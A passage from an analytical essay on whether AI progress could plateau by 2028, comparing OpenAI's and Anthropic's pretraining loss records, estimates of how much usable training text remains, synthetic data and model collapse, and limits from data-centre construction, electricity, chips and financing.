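| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

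Loss fell by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, a span of just over two years, and stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. For the models most people used, it was nearly true in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had levelled off. Ability kept rising, however. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the ECI according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, about 26 points more than GPT-4, although its base model had nearly the same loss.

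OpenAI had not reached a technical limit either. GPT-4.5 was larger than other models released around the same time and had a clearly lower loss, so more scale still helped. But OpenAI did not build its next flagship models on an equally strong base, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, in 2026, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. The first part of the recent improvement therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier with a bigger model.

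Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the curve then steepened. They fitted two straight lines to the data, and the best fit has the lines meeting in February 2026. The second line rises at 0.156 a year, about seven times as steeply as the first, even though they left out the unreleased model. The multiple ranges from about four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

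The scaling law predicts the opposite, since each tenfold increase in compute should lower loss by less than the one before. If the formula's exponents stayed the same, loss could fall seven times as fast only if effective compute grew more than seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A developer whose effective compute had doubled every year would then need to increase it more than 128-fold every year. No developer can keep that up, so the break must have a temporary cause or some other explanation.

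### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI released several years of delayed progress at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment replying to METR, does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. According to gw, it is also widely known in the field that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used existing computing capacity that it had been unable to turn into a better base model. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra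 left enough time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size.

If this explanation is right, the flat years and the steep months are part of one trend, and its rate is the average over both. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or by nearly 0.06 a year counting from GPT-3.5. Once the backlog is gone, loss should fall at roughly that rate, which is two or three times the pace of the flat years and about a third of the pace of the steep months.

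Larger training runs could account for much of the fall in loss without any backlog of ideas. The compute required depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, then getting from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 3 times as much effective compute with a floor of zero, 18 times with a floor of 0.5, and nearly 70 times with a floor of 0.6. The first two increases are quite feasible in nineteen months for a company that had been holding back. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the matter by separating the gains due to compute from those due to new ideas.

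A third possibility is that research itself has become faster, mainly because AI systems now do part of it. The best evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's interval for this estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR tentatively attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts this attribution. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has had one such break, so Anthropic's may be the same speed-up from reasoning models, arriving later.

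That is a reasonable objection to reading the ECI as proof of automated research, but it cannot explain the fall in loss. Reinforcement learning barely changes a base model's loss, so something in pretraining must have improved too. That improvement could still have come from ordinary human research, since we can't tell from the loss alone whether a person or an AI agent had the idea.

Finally, the break could be an artefact of the measurement, a worry the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has raised about the shape of the chart. Don't Worry About the Vase reports his worry and doubts that he is right, but considers it possible. It also notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Random noise from a small sample probably doesn't explain the break. If scores on single tokens vary by about 2 and are independent, the average over even 10,000 tokens is accurate to about 0.02, and the loss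 fell by 0.14. Much of the noise also cancels in a comparison of two models, because every model reads the same text.

Bias is a more serious concern than noise, because a small sample of one company's code may be unrepresentative. Pretraining teams adjust the share of code in the training mix, according to Raschka, and a team that raised it would lower its model's loss on this test by more than it improved the model at anything else. Recent models would also do well if AI had written some of the test code, because code in a familiar style is easier to predict. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article lists routine choices that change a model's loss but have little effect on its final ability, such as how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines towards the end of training.

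A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the chart, but in a different place. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. A file of 1,000 old tokens with a loss of 0.91 per token might become 950 new ones, and a model that predicted the file equally well would then have a loss of 0.96 per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors were better relative to GPT-4 than the chart shows, and the flat stretch should be less flat. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI later switched to a smaller vocabulary.

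### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, are a partial check on OpenAI's because a quirk in OpenAI's test code would not affect them. Anthropic's losses are lower because it uses different test data, and METR warns against comparing the two series directly. The values in the table below come from 机器之心. It dates Fable 5.2 to September, but the table uses 9 November, the release date given in Epoch AI's newsletter.

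| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
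| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 (release) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. METR, in an update that Techkoll reports, more cautiously says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. It then fell by another 0.013 by Fable 5.2. That is about 0.022 a year using the model's November release date, or 0.031 using the September date that 机器之心 gives. The rate doubles, to roughly 0.043 a year, only when counting the strongest unreleased model. Much of the fall from 0.279 to 0.250 may also have come in early 2026, which would make the year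 as a whole look steeper. Anthropic's record therefore supports a modest acceleration, far less than a sevenfold one.

METR suggests that part of the difference lies in the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. Consistent with this, OpenAI's loss fell by 26% between its first model in the record and its latest, and Anthropic's fell by 28%. The comparison is crude because the percentages come from two different tests, whose lowest possible losses may differ. But if gw's account is right, we would expect similar total declines, with Anthropic's steady and OpenAI's sudden. This pattern is harder to explain if OpenAI's pretraining suddenly became several times more productive than anyone else's.

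Anthropic's figures also show that most of its 2026 models used less computation than outsiders had assumed, yet loss kept falling. For at least one leading developer, better methods and data, not just larger training runs, seem to explain much of the improvement.

Within a single company, models with lower loss are usually, but not always, more capable. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Loss and score move together more closely over longer periods. The three internal models gained 10.5 points in three months as their loss fell by 0.013.

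### Why the index shows no break

If base models began to improve several times faster in February 2026, one might expect the ECI to have started rising faster then too. METR finds no such break in the ECI or in its own index of capability. In a research note of 5 December 2026, reported by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose an explanation. Models differ in the quality of their base and in how well they turn additional output tokens into better answers. On both indices, models can write at length before they answer, so progress in either raises the score. If OpenAI at first improved its models' use of output tokens while their base quality was flat, and later improved base quality more than the use of tokens, the scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR describes its notes as less reviewed than its reports and does not present this one as the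 view of the whole organisation.

The scores in OpenAI's record are consistent with the idea. From GPT-4o to o3, they rose by 22 points in eleven months, or 24 a year, with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they rose by 27 points in nineteen months, or 17 a year, while loss fell by 0.14. The one-off switch to reasoning models raised the rate in the first period. Even so, scores did not rise faster when base models improved greatly. That improvement seems to have replaced gains that had been coming from elsewhere.

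The mismatch could have other explanations. The last drops in loss may have come from tokens that matter little to the benchmarks, or they may overstate how much the models improved. The ECI may also lag behind the change. Scores since June 2026 have been above their earlier trend, but five months of scores are too few to tell whether this is the missing break.

If METR's explanation is right, the outlook is somewhat more fragile than the steady rise in ECI suggests. ECI can keep rising steadily after gains from either pretraining or reinforcement learning run out, as long as the other makes up the difference. OpenAI's progress appears to depend more on pretraining in 2026 than it did in 2024, so if pretraining loss stopped falling again, progress would slow more than it would have then, unless gains from reinforcement learning picked up again.

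### After the break

The explanations imply different dates for a released OpenAI model to reach a loss of 0.70, the upper edge of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about April 2027. At the 0.04 to 0.06 a year that a one-time release of delayed work implies, it would do so between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would do so in the second half of 2029.

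Delayed research and unused compute would produce a jump that cannot be repeated, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once. A shift in the training mix towards code would also produce a one-time jump. Larger runs can continue to lower loss, but each step costs several times as much as the last and depends on whether investors keep paying. Of these explanations, only faster research implies that the steep rate could last through 2028 or increase, and that requires AI systems to keep getting better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, but he has access to the unpublished results and still says only "conceivably". If the break is an artefact, it is not evidence about the next two years, and Anthropic's steadier record is the better guide.

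On present evidence, the most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of causes, mainly the release of delayed work. This fits the timing, the return to GPT-4.5's level, and the smaller acceleration at Anthropic. If so, OpenAI's loss will fall more slowly at some point in 2027 or 2028, and commentators will then say that scaling has ended, though only one input will have slowed. Loss would stop falling altogether, as it nearly did at OpenAI for almost three years, only if a developer stopped improving its data and methods as well as its compute. Even then, the models would probably keep improving, at about half their recent pace if Ivanov's estimate for open models applies.

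Companies have already made some of the next year's progress in models they haven't released. OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.70. Anthropic's strongest internal model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the company's index, about half a year's progress at the recent ECI rate. If a model that strong is released in 2027 and Epoch AI's index shows a similar gain, that gain alone would exceed the 3.5 points a year that separate a slowdown from a plateau.

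Much of the progress beyond those models depends on what data is left to train on. In small experiments using up to 10^19 operations, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for the largest models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data. Those models also need far more text.

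## Training data: whether it is running out

People have written a limited amount of text and add to it slowly, while developers have trained each generation of models on far more text than the last. If both trends continue, the largest training sets will eventually include all the human-written text worth using, and pretraining will lose one of its sources of improvement.

### How much text there is

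The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They estimate that Google's index contains 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

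Villalobos and colleagues then make two adjustments. Much of the web is poor training material, and they estimate that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which multiplies the effective stock by two to five. With both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is roughly equivalent to using 100 trillion tokens of distinct, decent text three times each.

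By 2024, training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely in 2028. In the 2022 version of the paper, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. The amount of text had grown little since then, but they moved the date back because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text a few times in training does little harm.

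Researchers still cite the estimate in 2026, but a direct count suggests it may be a little low. Villalobos and colleagues had put Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open training sets, at 130 trillion tokens, with an upper limit of 260 trillion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a copy of the archive that ends before 2023 and has 240 trillion tokens.

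When the data will run out depends on how large today's training sets are and how fast they grow. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A stock of 300 trillion tokens is about nine times that. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a ninefold increase takes two and a half years, so a developer that started from 33 trillion in mid-2026 would reach the limit around the start of 2029. The table repeats the calculation for other stocks and growth rates. The 3.7-fold rate is Epoch AI's more recent figure for language models, and the 1.7-fold rate is DeepSeek's annual growth since its previous generation, which used 15 trillion tokens in December 2024.

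| Growth per year | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | mid-2028 | autumn 2030 | late 2032 |
| 2.4-fold | late 2027 | start of 2029 | mid-2030 |
| 3.7-fold | spring 2027 | early 2028 | early 2029 |

The slower rates look more realistic now. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek's model used a year later, so the largest published training sets have hardly grown. That could mean good text is already scarce, or that developers preferred to use their compute for reinforcement learning.

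The leading American companies do not publish the size of their training sets, but the compute they use gives a rough idea. Reaching a given loss takes the least compute at about 20 tokens per weight, which for 10^26 operations means 18 trillion tokens. Developers usually train smaller models on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Patel and Han say that leading models have up to 100 times the standard 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, 10^26 operations would take 180 trillion tokens. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so even heavy overtraining would leave them below the median stock. A run of 5 × 10^26, near the top of public estimates, would take about 410 trillion tokens at the same ratio and exceed the median stock. Some developers may therefore have reached the limit already, in which case loss fell during 2026 despite it.

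### More passes over the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. A model trained on the same passage too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far a developer could get with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, in their case 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, both extra passes and larger models eventually made the loss worse. They fixed this with stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training and discourages the model from storing details that help with only one passage. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell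 steadily as models grew, towards a floor of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further, possibly because each model picks up different features of the same text. They estimate that a developer using both methods could match the ordinary recipe with 5.17 times less text.

Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model to imitate eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. The bigger uncertainty is whether the method works at scale, because DeepSeek's training set is 165,000 times as large as theirs. The 5.17-fold gain is also a limit that developers approach only by using ever more compute, and even the full gain would offset less than two years of 2.4-fold annual growth.

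*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) later found that the number of useful passes over the same text depends heavily on the batch size, which is how much text a model reads before each adjustment of its weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on a billion tokens of text, reducing the batch to 64 sequences raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20. Small batches make the adjustments noisier, which probably hinders memorising. Further changes, such as joining the documents into new sequences on every pass, raised the number to 32.

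The drawback is that small batches take longer. They require many more adjustments, which have to happen one after another, so extra chips can speed up training only to a limited extent. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens, would need more than 20 years to learn nearly everything it can from them. Companies that want a new model every few months will stop far earlier.

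### What better text has been worth

Patel and Han's experiment compares the gains from better text with those from better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover both network design and training. The first corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent ones such as UltraFineWeb contain pages from across the web, selected by trained classifiers as the most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora from different years, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 operations.

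The study scored models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because each model had learned from different text and comparing their losses would have been unfair. The 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from model design, both measured at the largest budget, were mostly independent. Simply adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, with data improving efficiency by about 51% a year and model design by about 24%.

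Patel and Han point out several limits besides the small size of their models. The tests are easy, and their scores are noisier than loss would have been. Measuring efficiency also undervalues model research, because much of that research went into keeping very large training runs from failing. Patel and Han did not study synthetic data.

At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 10^19 operations reads only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. None of the corpora would have run short at this scale, so the twelvefold gain came from better text rather than more of it. The experiment therefore shows how much developers have gained from choosing text well, but not what happens when they run out of text.

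If better data has been the main source of gains in pretraining, a data shortage would limit that source. The web is not growing much, and developers can improve their selection from a fixed collection only up to a point. Patel and Han conclude that the main source of pretraining gains would stall if synthetic data turned out to be of little use, though they see no particular reason to expect that.

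Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that the same gains in the corpora came mostly from researchers learning which pages to keep and how to process them. He sees the improvement as more like an algorithmic advance than a new supply of text. Researchers can test such ideas with small experiments, and AI systems could take over much of the work. On this view, data could keep improving for some time after the supply of new text has run out.

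### When filtering stops paying

Strict filtering improves the training text but leaves less of it, so developers use up the stock faster. Mohri and colleagues note that one widely used filter reduces Common Crawl's 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. They tested whether developers need filters by training models on a random sample of 670 million tokens, both unfiltered and after each of five filters. The smallest models did better with filtered text however long they trained, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did better with the unfiltered sample.

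Mohri and colleagues found that even damaged text helped. When they added documents with their words in random order, the larger models eventually beat those trained on the original sample alone. A model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about Paris and France that the two words are related. The exception would be convincing but false text, which they found to be rare in the subjects they checked.

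By their extrapolation, large models would need about 10^30 operations of compute to benefit from the whole archive. That is 2,000 times the largest current estimate they cite, and would take five and a half years to reach at fourfold growth a year. No developer will reach it by the end of 2028. But developers can relax their filters gradually, and can use weaker text in ways that take less compute. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that labelling documents by quality and keeping them all worked better than discarding the worst. Training on only the top tier made results worse beyond about 10^21 operations, probably because the model overfitted once it had used up the best text.

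The usable stock of text therefore grows with the compute available to process it. A developer that switched from training on the best fifth of the web to all of it would have five times as much text, although the added text would improve a model less per token.

### Other sources of human data

Closed platforms and messaging apps hold a great deal of text that search engines cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that including it could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens before filtering. That would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows exponentially. Using private messages would violate people's privacy, and competing companies own different parts of the supply. Images and video add the equivalent of 1,650 trillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues consider too little to prevent a shortage. Paying people to write enough new text is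 impractical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can produce text much more cheaply than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Developers already train on large amounts of this kind of synthetic data. It makes up more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee.

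The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. A model learns from a finite sample, so it misses some rare words and ideas and gets others slightly wrong. The next model learns those errors and adds its own. After several generations, the text becomes uniform and unrealistic.

Whether this happens depends on what becomes of the original data. Suppose that each "model" is just an estimate of people's average height, and that sampling error gives the first estimate a variance of v. If each later model sees only a sample generated from the one before, the errors accumulate, and after n generations the variance is nv. Now suppose that each model uses all the data so far, including the original measurements. The nth sample is only 1/n of the total, so it moves the estimate by only 1/n of its own error. The variance is then

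v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.64v, however many generations follow.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds the same contrast in linear regression. The error grows with every generation if synthetic data replaces the real data, but soon levels off if synthetic data is added to the real data. Developers are in the second situation because they can keep their old copies of the web.

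*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the simplified models it analyses, mixing real and synthetic data does not solve the problem, and the best policy is to give synthetic data almost no weight. The two results are compatible because a model can avoid getting worse indefinitely and still gain nothing from the added text. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers use "model collapse" for several outcomes, and that a steady share of real data is enough to prevent it in some settings but is not always necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that developers who also collect new real data for each round of training can prevent collapse by giving that data enough weight. Pooling all the data without weights is always worse than using the best mixture.

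These theories mostly leave out selection. A company can have a model write a million proofs and keep only those that pass a checker, so the surviving proofs contain information the model alone did not have. Villalobos and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic data worked reliably only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. History and law have no comparable way to remove plausible mistakes, so the quality of synthetic text in those fields depends much more on the quality of the model that wrote it.

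### What a shortage could do by the end of 2028

A plateau within the period would have to begin by the end of 2027. On the arithmetic above, a developer at DeepSeek's level would run out of data by then only if the stock were near the low end of the estimated range and training sets began growing at their earlier rate again. Developers that overtrain heavily could run out sooner.

Running out of new text would not immediately stop progress from pretraining. Part of a model's loss depends on its size, so a larger model trained on the same amount of text would still have a lower loss. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could keep improving its models by making them larger, until it had gained as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would normally bring. Progress would then level off. Compute for pretraining has grown about fourfold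 a year, so a hundredfold increase represents over three years of progress at the usual rate. However, the gains would shrink over that period, and the larger models would cost more to run.

Companies could also spend more on data. Greenblatt guesses that they spend ten to twenty times as much on compute as on data, so they could easily afford better text if data becomes the bottleneck.

In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data could make scaling stagnate (quoted in Villalobos et al.). That still seems reasonable for pretraining alone through the end of 2028, but it seems too high for a plateau in overall ability, because reinforcement learning does not depend on a growing supply of human text.

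A shortage would more likely make progress uneven. Models would keep improving at programming and mathematics, where developers can generate and check new material, but would improve more slowly in subjects that depend on what people happen to have written down. The main capability measures might barely show the slowdown, because they rely heavily on programming and mathematics. OpenAI's loss record probably wouldn't show it either, because the company measures loss on its own code.

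## Compute, money and deliberate restraint

A larger model can make up for some of the missing text, as long as its developer can afford the extra compute. The size of a training run is

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that now serves as a common unit, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

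Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, better chips or longer runs. Extending a four-month run to a year would triple its compute, but longer runs help least because developers can make that extension only once and the model would be out of date when it finished. More and better chips both cost money, so growth in training compute depends mostly on budgets.

### The largest sites

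According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for electrical power has grown only 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. Most of the difference comes from better chips, which deliver roughly 40% more computation per watt each year. The rest of the growth in computing capacity comes from bigger sites.

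| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | Cedar Rapids | QTS | 3.5 million |
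| January 2028 | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

The last four rows are projections that Epoch AI made in June 2026. Colossus 2 had indeed become the largest site by November. Capacity would grow 3.4-fold in the 18 months from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, lengthening the doubling time from seven months to about ten. On the old trend, the record would reach 6.5 million by January 2028.

Growth slows even more when measured by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. Its power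 estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and its database covers only 44% of the world's AI compute, so it could be missing a larger site.

One site is also a poor guide to a company's total capacity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 GW by the end of 2027, OpenAI's capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Both comparisons suggest that compute growth will slow but not come close to stopping.

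Even today's sites are far larger than a typical pretraining run needs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which Colossus 2 could perform in under three days at 40% utilisation. Companies need the rest of their capacity to serve customers, run experiments and do reinforcement learning. A shortage of compute would therefore hurt those activities long before it stopped anyone from training a larger base model.

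### Construction time, electricity and chips

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in a little under two years. A company that breaks ground in January 2027 would open its site in late 2028, and would then need several more months to train and test a model there. Construction time therefore already limits the computing power available for new models by the end of 2028. Bad news over the next year would do little to reduce the capacity opening in 2027, because companies have already begun building those sites. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, should grow from 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million by January 2028.

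Electricity looks sufficient through 2027 but tight after that. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives his estimate that the United States can add about 20 GW a year by restarting nuclear plants, upgrading the grid and building gas turbines. OpenAI's forecast requires about 10 GW over two years, which would leave room for several companies with similar plans. But to grow another 2.5-fold in 2028, OpenAI would have to add 18 GW that year, nearly all that Patel thinks the country can add. If its competitors wanted as much, most would get only a fraction of it.

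Patel expects memory to run short before power does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it, and he predicts that memory and processor chips will be the main bottlenecks by 2030. Supply is still growing, though. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

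A chip shortage would also take a long time to stop the growth of compute. A company that has tripled its capacity in a year added two thirds of its current capacity in that year. If it can buy only that same amount in each of the next two years, its total grows by 67% in the first year and 40% in the second. It then has 2.3 times as much compute as it started with, compared with nine times if it had kept tripling.

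### Who pays

The four largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spent $224 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz cites projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. That is growth of 84% in 2025 and a projected 45% to 69% in 2026, so spending was already growing more slowly before investors became nervous. Epoch AI expected capital investment by these four companies and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference.

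Capital is likely to limit growth before electricity does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 18 GW that OpenAI would need in 2028 would cost up to $900 billion, well above the four cloud companies' combined projected investment for 2026. OpenAI rents much of its capacity and can spread its payments over years, but somebody has to finance the construction. If its backers put up $300 billion, it could add 6 GW, and its compute would grow by 50% in 2028.

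The case for continued investment is that customers want more than the companies can supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping pace with demand, and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. But companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will sell, so an overestimate is expensive. Stanford University's AI100 panel, which assesses the field every five years, found that AI's benefits do not show up in macroeconomic data or company returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). Strong demand and poor returns can coexist, because a company can sell all its current capacity and still lose money on what it is building for next year.

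In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It also noted that the largest developers were planning projects costing far more than their profits and perhaps more than they could raise themselves. They therefore depend on partners and lenders, whose confidence has since weakened.

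The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. in "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month". On 5 November alone, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, The Next Web reported in "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months". Reuters, in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, only slightly lower than on 5 November, according to Xinhua's "U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens". Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but these falls do not yet amount to a collapse in funding.

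### How a financing shock would reach the models

A funding shortage would first affect how developers use the chips they already have. A developer that could no longer raise money would have to rely on its revenue, and the quickest way to increase revenue is to move chips from research to serving paying customers, which it could do within weeks. Researchers would then run fewer experiments and do less reinforcement learning, so the models released six months to a year later would be weaker than they would otherwise have been.

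Half-built sites would matter next. A building and its power supply cost less than the chips, which arrive near the end of construction. An owner short of cash could finish the building and leave it partly empty, so the projections for late 2027 and 2028 are less certain than satellite pictures of the sites suggest. Projects that companies never started would matter last, mostly for models released in 2029 or later.

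By a rough calculation, a milder shock would clearly slow improvement but not stop it. Suppose that spending on new compute stops growing but does not fall, so that a company's capacity grows 2.3-fold over two years instead of ninefold. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor. Compute alone would then remove about 12% of that loss over the two years instead of 28%, assuming that pretraining keeps its share of the chips and that text is not scarce. Better algorithms would add to both figures.

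A financing shock would cause a plateau by the end of 2028 only if companies cut research compute well below its present level and better methods failed to make up the loss. The shock would probably have to come by mid-2027, because weaker research takes time to show up in released models.

### Votes against data centres

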